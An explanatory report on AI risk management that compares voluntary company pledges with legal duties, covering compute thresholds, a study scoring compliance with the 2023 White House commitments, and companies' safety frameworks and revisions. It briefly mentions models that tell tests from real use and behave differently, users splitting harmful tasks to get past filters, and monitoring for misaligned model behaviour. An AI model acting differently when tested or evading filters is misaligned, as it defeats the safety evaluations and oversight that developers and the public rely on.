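# Voluntary commitments and legal duties in AI risk management: which practices governments now require, and with what effect

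## What AI risk management consists of, and how a promise becomes a duty

AI risk management is the work of finding out what harm an AI model could do, making that harm less likely, and responding when it happens anyway. The companies that build the most capable models first did this work under promises, some made on their own initiative and some made at the request of governments. Since August 2025, the European Union, several US states and some Asian countries have turned part of those promises into law. These laws make it possible to ask which practices companies must follow and whether companies now behave differently than they did under promises.

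### General-purpose and frontier models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The EU's AI Act, the main European statute on AI, uses the term as a legal category, which covers a model that writes essays, code and legal summaries. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, however much computation went into it.

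*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, distinguishes AI models from the systems built around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers make a model in two long stages. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text, images or audio through a neural network while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called parameters or weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower data and feedback. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question someone types, is called inference. According to the report, a growing share of the improvement in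 models since early 2025 has come from post-training and from extra computation at inference. This matters for how laws pick out the models they cover.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but nobody has found a natural cutoff between them and other models. US state laws set one by the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) sets no cutoff and defines the frontier by capability, because the frontier keeps moving.

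### From threat model to incident report

Bengio and colleagues sort risk management practices into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the process. A developer encounters these practices as a sequence of seven steps.

Risk management starts with identifying what could go wrong. In threat modelling, a developer maps the steps by which malicious use or a malfunction of the model could lead to harm. Meta does this to anticipate misuse of its models. The developer then tests the model, often by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and, for example, search for prompts that bypass the model's safety restrictions. A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because red teams with little time or access miss things, and because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and behave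 differently in them.

Test results are of little use until the developer has set a limit, a level of ability that it will treat as too dangerous without further protection. Under the safety framework that OpenAI used in 2025, a model counted as "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until its safeguards met the standard for that level. The fourth step is to add safeguards, and a typical one is a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. Users can sometimes get round a filter by breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, so developers use several layers of protection and hope that one will catch what another misses.

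Then somebody has to decide whether to release the model. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The companies made this decision alone. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

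After release, the developer watches for incidents. Companies monitor how people use their models and close accounts they find are being used for crime, and their security analyses have found state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. The last step is incident reporting, in which the developer notifies an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Reports should inform the next round of threat modelling. Few such reports exist, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason why nobody can say with much confidence how much the other six steps reduce risk.

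### Training compute as a legal trigger

Doing all this for every model would be absurd, so a law needs some way to pick out the models that warrant it. Most legislators have chosen training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For large language models of the usual design there is a quick estimate, which the European Commission includes in its guidelines:

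C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the developer cuts the text into. The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the algorithm works out how to correct the network.

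Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) rounds to 4 × 10²⁵. This is well above 10²⁵, the threshold at which the AI Act presumes "systemic risk", its term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A small language model in the Commission's annex, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 500 times less than Llama.

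A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. One image generator in the annex used 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, which makes about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

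Training compute is attractive as a measure mostly for administrative reasons. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, attribute its popularity to how easily it identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance. A developer can estimate compute before training ends, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is quantifiable and detectable and depends on a concentrated chip industry, and compares its role to that of uranium enrichment in managing nuclear risk. The proxy also works up to a point, because more training compute has fairly predictably produced better models.

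Compute does not measure danger, and its more careful defenders do not use it that way. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) treat a threshold as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a less direct proxy for risk than capability, which is itself imperfect, and concludes that compute should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

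Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. The last needs no extra training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model had to answer in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it could try repeatedly or reason at length. The factor of a hundred is only an illustration, because the trade-off between training and inference compute varies from task to task. Ansari also finds that existing regimes ignore compute at inference. That comparison covers just three instruments, and only the AI Act is a statute in force, so it supports a claim about Europe better than one about the world.

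Developers can also stay under the compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Commission's counting rules contribute to this problem, because a provider must count the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the large "parent" model. Better algorithms also lower the compute needed for any given ability every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

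A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and, as the industry grows, cover many ordinary ones. ESM3, a protein model, used about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that its abilities could justify the stricter duties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in an undated count, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

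Most of these objections are strongest against a threshold used alone. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the threshold's critics propose doing this for ESM3. But the Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it, and the threshold was meant to bring such models to its attention.

### Five degrees of bindingness

Once a law covers a model, the next question is what it can make the developer do. Suppose a company announces that it will test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and will hold back any model that fails. How much that promise binds the company depends on what, if anything, enforces it, and there are roughly five possibilities.

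1. A pledge with no sanction. The company has given its word, perhaps at a summit and in front of ministers. If it skips the test it may lose reputation, staff or customers, but no authority can act on the broken promise as such.

2. A public promise that a regulator can enforce as a deceptive statement. No law made the company promise anything, but consumer law forbids it to mislead people. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can treat a broken code-of-conduct commitment as misleading, if the commitment was firm and verifiable and the company had told customers it was bound. The offence lies in the false statement. A company that never promised the test commits no offence by leaving it out.

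3. A duty to publish a framework and follow it. The law obliges the company to write down how it will handle severe risks, to publish the document, and to keep to it. The company still chooses most of the content, including how hard the biological test is and what counts as failing. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier models, works largely in this way.

4. Duties whose content the law sets. The statute itself tells the company to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The AI Act does this for models with systemic risk. Some of the detail stays flexible: the EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance with these binding duties, and a company that does not sign it has to show compliance by other means.

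5. Approval before release. The company may not put the model on the market until an authority has agreed, as with a new medicine. The AI Act stops short of this. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and if the Commission then does nothing, the model can go on sale. Under an approval regime, inaction would keep it off the market.

The scale ranks promises and duties by the consequences of breaking them, not by how much they require. A pledge can require far more than a statute. A commitment can also move along the scale while its text stays the same. For example, a company that published a safety framework in 2024 as a pure pledge has to obey it once a law of the third kind applies.

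The second and third degrees both tie a company's legal exposure to how much it has said. A more specific framework therefore carries more legal risk, and a cautious lawyer will suggest vaguer wording. Fixing the content in law removes that problem, but legislators then have to know which tests and safeguards are worth requiring. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on what works in practice as limited. They warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and that waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

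### The position in February 2026, and since

In a survey published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management initiatives were voluntary and that a few jurisdictions were beginning to require some practices by law. They cited the AI Act, SB 53 and South Korea's framework act on AI, and judged it too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect company practice or the risks themselves.

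The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year, so a provider that ignored them faced no greater penalty from Brussels than one that broke a voluntary pledge. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU also amended the Act during 2026, and it is expected to take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026.

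Most countries have done less. Qiao and colleagues examined the public record of 24 countries through August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

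## The White House commitments of 2023, and a study of whether companies kept them

The first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government were to the White House. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

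The administration presented the commitments as a temporary measure, calling them "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). That text includes no penalty for breaking a commitment and no procedure for checking whether a company has broken one.

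### The eight commitments

In plain words, the companies agreed to:

1. Red-team major new models, using both their own staff and independent experts, for risks that include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments, and join a forum that develops common safety standards.
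3. Protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to staff who need it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing the weights securely.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, or else add AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.
5. Develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of a file's origin) so that people can recognise AI-generated audio and images.
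6. Publish a report with each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations, the uses it is and is not suited to, and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, privacy and the protection of children.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

An outsider can check some of these commitments much more easily than others. Public reporting is the easiest, because companies promised to publish reports and the text lists what a report should contain. Bug bounties are nearly as easy, since companies have to publicize them to attract reports. The commitment on model weights is quite specific, but everything it requires happens inside the company. The red-teaming commitment lists the risks to test for but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The commitment on societal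 risks is the vaguest, since companies "commit generally" to such things as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children".

The July text also leaves a gap in scope, because where it mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any then on the market. It lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as the models to surpass. On a literal reading, a company that never surpassed GPT-4 could sign the commitments and have no model subject to the red-teaming or reporting duties.

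### How the study scored 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025, proceedings of the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no criteria taken from the wording of the White House text, including two for bug bounties and seven for public reporting.

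The White House wording was often too loose to score directly, so the researchers wrote a more specific test for each criterion. To earn the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. For criteria about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. This follows the version that the September signatories received, which covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best and so closes much of the gap in the July version.

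The researchers accepted as evidence only documents that the companies had published themselves (blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies), not press reports or leaks. They searched by hand and also used a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search engine, for anything each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each criterion. Two researchers then independently scored each company on each criterion, with a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole group discussed their disagreements.

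The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous, because two people answering yes/no questions by flipping coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments, so the final scores depend a good deal on how one group of researchers read a vague text.

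### The scores

The mean score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 criteria, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The averages for each commitment varied about as widely, from 23% to 92%, according to the score table in the full version of the paper.

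| Commitment | Criteria | Mean score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Bug bounties | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
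| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 1 | 10 |

The score for watermarking is high partly because the researchers gave all four points by default to the half of the companies that made no models producing audio or images. The other eight companies still averaged 83.9%, better than the average for any other commitment, although one of them, Apple, scored zero. Many of the eight follow an industry standard for labelling content, developed by a coalition called C2PA.

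Companies did worst at keeping, or at least documenting, their commitment to secure model weights. Officials had described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system", and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The paper's results section gives an average score of 22.9% for this commitment, which includes full marks for Palantir because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models. The abstract gives 17%, which is what the average would be if Palantir had scored zero. No other company met more than two of the three criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and Anthropic was the only developer to document a programme for detecting insider threats.

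All 16 companies got credit for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did under agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list. None of the 16 met the criterion on helping citizens understand AI.

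### Silence, defaults and vague wording

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no sufficient public document, so the company may have kept its promise without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that companies have a legitimate reason to say little about security, since details of how they guard their weights could help a thief. They respond that at least one company met each criterion on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible. This is a reasonable argument for asking for more disclosure, but it doesn't establish that the silent companies left their weights unprotected. Anthropic lost a point on limiting access to weights because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically saying that they restricted access to weights.

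Silence is stronger evidence of a broken commitment when it concerns red-teaming, because the companies agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their public reports. A company that published nothing about testing a model within scope therefore broke its commitment, even if it tested the model privately.

The rubric is stricter than the White House commitments on one point, bug bounties. The commitments let a company either set up bounties for its AI systems or include those systems in an existing bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate criteria, so Adobe, which had added its image generator to its existing programme, scored 50% even though it had done what the commitment required. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two, so half kept the commitment as written, although the average score for it was 34%.

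Elsewhere the scoring was lenient. OpenAI and Microsoft each earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with organisations such as Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. Meta earned it the same way, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the goal. They were much stricter on education. OpenAI and Microsoft had put $2 million into a fund for AI literacy, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. It is hard to see why the partnerships earned a point and the fund did not. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

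The default marks also raise the overall average. They account for at least 35 of the 256 points awarded: four for each of the eight companies without audio or image models, and three for Palantir's weights. Leaving these judgements out lowers the overall rate from 53% to just under 50%. The effect is larger for Palantir, because defaults make up half of its 14 points.

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* got broadly similar results when she asked the first seven signatories in July 2024 what they had done. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting. Companies' own accounts of their compliance are less reliable. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about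 its models, and Salesforce pointed to a bug bounty programme that, as far as its documents show, does not cover its AI systems.

### Whether the pledge changed anything

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had an effect. The researchers counted evidence from January 2023 onwards, more than six months before the first companies signed and almost 19 months before Apple did, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing before it signed. There are also no comparison scores from before the pledge or for similar companies that never signed.

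The scores give some reason to think that the pledge drew companies that already had good practices more than it improved what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff, so the first group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. The White House text covered frontier models and went first to the companies building them.

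Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, predicts scores even better. Its six members, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap is circular, because Amazon, for instance, earned two of its information-sharing points for belonging to the forum. Two points out of 30 are worth 6.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap. The rest may reflect the forum's influence, or that its members are large developers with more staff to write safety documents, but the study cannot separate these explanations.

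Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they were kept, and that they be tailored to each company's role. They also recommend that signatories publish a report after about six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether their behaviour had changed. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023, and nobody can now establish with much confidence what the companies were doing before they signed.

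### After January 2025

The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The rescission did not undo the voluntary commitments, which were the companies' own promises. But the officials who had asked for them had left, and no one in government had any particular reason to remind the companies of them.

Within weeks, Anthropic had removed the commitments from the transparency hub on its website. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the removal, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic left up a separate Biden-era pledge on AI-generated sexual images. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias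 And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. The study, published in August 2025, after the removal, still praised Anthropic's tracking page as an example for other companies. In the July 2026 version of that page, Anthropic links its safety practices to several later pledges, including the G7 code of conduct and the commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024, but not to the White House commitments of 2023.

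It is unclear whether the commitments still apply. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but the text does not specify whose regulations. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now cover some of these issues, including safety testing and public reporting. A company could argue that these laws have replaced the commitments. A critic could reply that the companies made the commitments to the US federal government, which has passed no such law, and that neither the AI Act nor SB 53 covers all of them.

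In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford points out that companies can drop a voluntary commitment whenever they like, usually with little consequence. Google, for example, said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed that promise in 2025. Wildeford still thinks such promises are worth having, partly because courts in negligence cases often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. If most developers red-team their models because they promised to, a developer that skips the testing may be liable for the resulting harm, even if it never made that promise.

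## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

The White House had written one set of promises for every company to sign. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments instead asked each developer to write its own rules for severe risks, publish them and keep to them. The resulting safety frameworks have different names. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

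### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. This group included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers, whereas nearly all the White House signatories had been American.

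The signatories promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, to be accountable for developing and deploying those models safely, and to be suitably transparent about their approach to outsiders, including governments. Most of the detail concerns risk management. Each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy that model at all. Each company also promised to publish its safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

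The Seoul commitments carry no greater penalty than the White House pledges did, but they are easier to check because they call for a document by a given date.

### Who published a framework, and when

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and first proposed such frameworks, found three to compare in August 2024. Several other companies waited for the deadline. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, listed new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and an updated one from Google DeepMind.

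xAI's was on time only in a formal sense. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, the February document was a draft made up largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed in August 2025, six months late.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two from later ones, Magic and NVIDIA. The other eight of the twenty signatories are not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI from the original group, and 01.AI and MiniMax from the later one. Some of these may have published something that METR did not count as a framework.

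### What the frameworks have in common

METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements and recorded which companies had each one.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Define abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security of model weights | Keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 | Naver |
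| Deployment safeguards | Limit access to dangerous abilities and prevent their misuse | 12 | None |
| Halting deployment | Hold back a model until safeguards are ready | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Halting development | Stop building a model until safeguards are ready | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation | Test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
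| Timing of evaluations | Say when and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | Set up internal and external oversight | 12 | None |
| Updating | Revise the framework over time | 12 | None |

The frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain all nine elements. Cohere's contains four; it deals mainly with harms such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and barely covers catastrophe. Every framework includes the two elements that are easiest to promise, oversight and future revision, which METR describes as "intentions". A third of the frameworks lack the promise that could burden a company the most, which is to halt development.

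The most common capability thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few companies add others. Google DeepMind, for example, has thresholds for harmful manipulation and for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Several companies set roughly the same threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" level begins when a model can meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which METR catalogued, had a threshold for significant help to people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's "High" level includes much the same case.

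The companies' baselines are less uniform. OpenAI measures help relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures additional expected harm relative to a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines matter because if a company compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, including rivals' chatbots, every model might add only a little and none would ever cross the threshold.

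A threshold is also useful only if the test can detect when a model reaches it. Full elicitation means drawing out the model's best performance in the test, for instance by giving it the tools and repeated attempts that a determined attacker would use. Five of the twelve frameworks do not include full elicitation, so a company could comply with them using a weak test. Nine specify when testing happens, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

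METR's counts record only whether an element is present. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, graded quality in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so about half of what the graders wanted was missing from every framework. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is and how demanding the standards are in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But the best framework could have scored 17 points higher by adopting practices that at least one competitor had already promised to follow.

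### One threshold, from trigger to response

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a current framework works when a company says it has crossed a threshold. Version 3.4 of the company's policy has been in effect since 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the threshold through the policy and the company's filings for its stock market listing.

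There are two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the baseline. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the second condition, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

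To count as a doubling under the policy, the pace must satisfy several conditions:

- It must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

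Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes such a doubling or expects one. An expected doubling counts because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, though METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. On 10 November, in an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety report's conclusion concerned only that model. But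 Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Anthropic plans to respond mostly by monitoring more closely. It intends to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models are aligned. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. It plans to describe its progress in risk reports, with outside review.

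None of this requires the company to stop anything. The policy also contains more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it was still "evaluating the implications".

### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required safeguards for each capability threshold, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise (Anthropic, 2026).

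According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also turned some safeguards into recommendations to the industry, including RAND Security Level 4, the fourth of five levels of protection for model weights defined by the think tank RAND. In exchange, Anthropic introduced regular risk reports, which assess the company's overall risk instead of one model at a time, and a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. GovAI's analysts initially had a "rather negative" reaction, but they stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

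Anthropic's main reason was competition, discussed below. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a second reason. Gallagher reports that he said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous ability could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

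This argument is stronger than it may sound, because a company that writes and marks its own test has a strong incentive to pass itself if failing means shutting down. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that it had met its threshold for automated research. A company would be very unlikely to do that if the declaration obliged it to stop work. A critic would answer that the declaration was easy to make because it had so few consequences.

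Gallagher objects to the law as much as to the policy. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with the statute. That document has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, which it could change freely, and changed them weeks later. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors funding billion-dollar training runs would not accept the cost.

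Not every revision has loosened the policy. Anthropic's change log records that version 3.2, of April 2026, gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two most recent risk reports.

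Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to match stricter competitors, but only where matching costs about the same. Neither clause therefore requires a company to spend much more on safety than its rivals do.

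A company can also leave its text alone and read it generously. Gallagher describes three cases:

- In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was made for coding.
- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity, and acknowledged that its safeguards against misalignment might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity.
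- Also in February 2026, Google upgraded its "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had managed 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and then that it had done additional ones.

The Midas Project campaigns on this subject, so its account of motives deserves some caution. But the xAI case needs little interpretation, because the rule included a number. The other two cases show how much can depend on a company's interpretation of its own wording.

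### Why competition wears down unilateral promises

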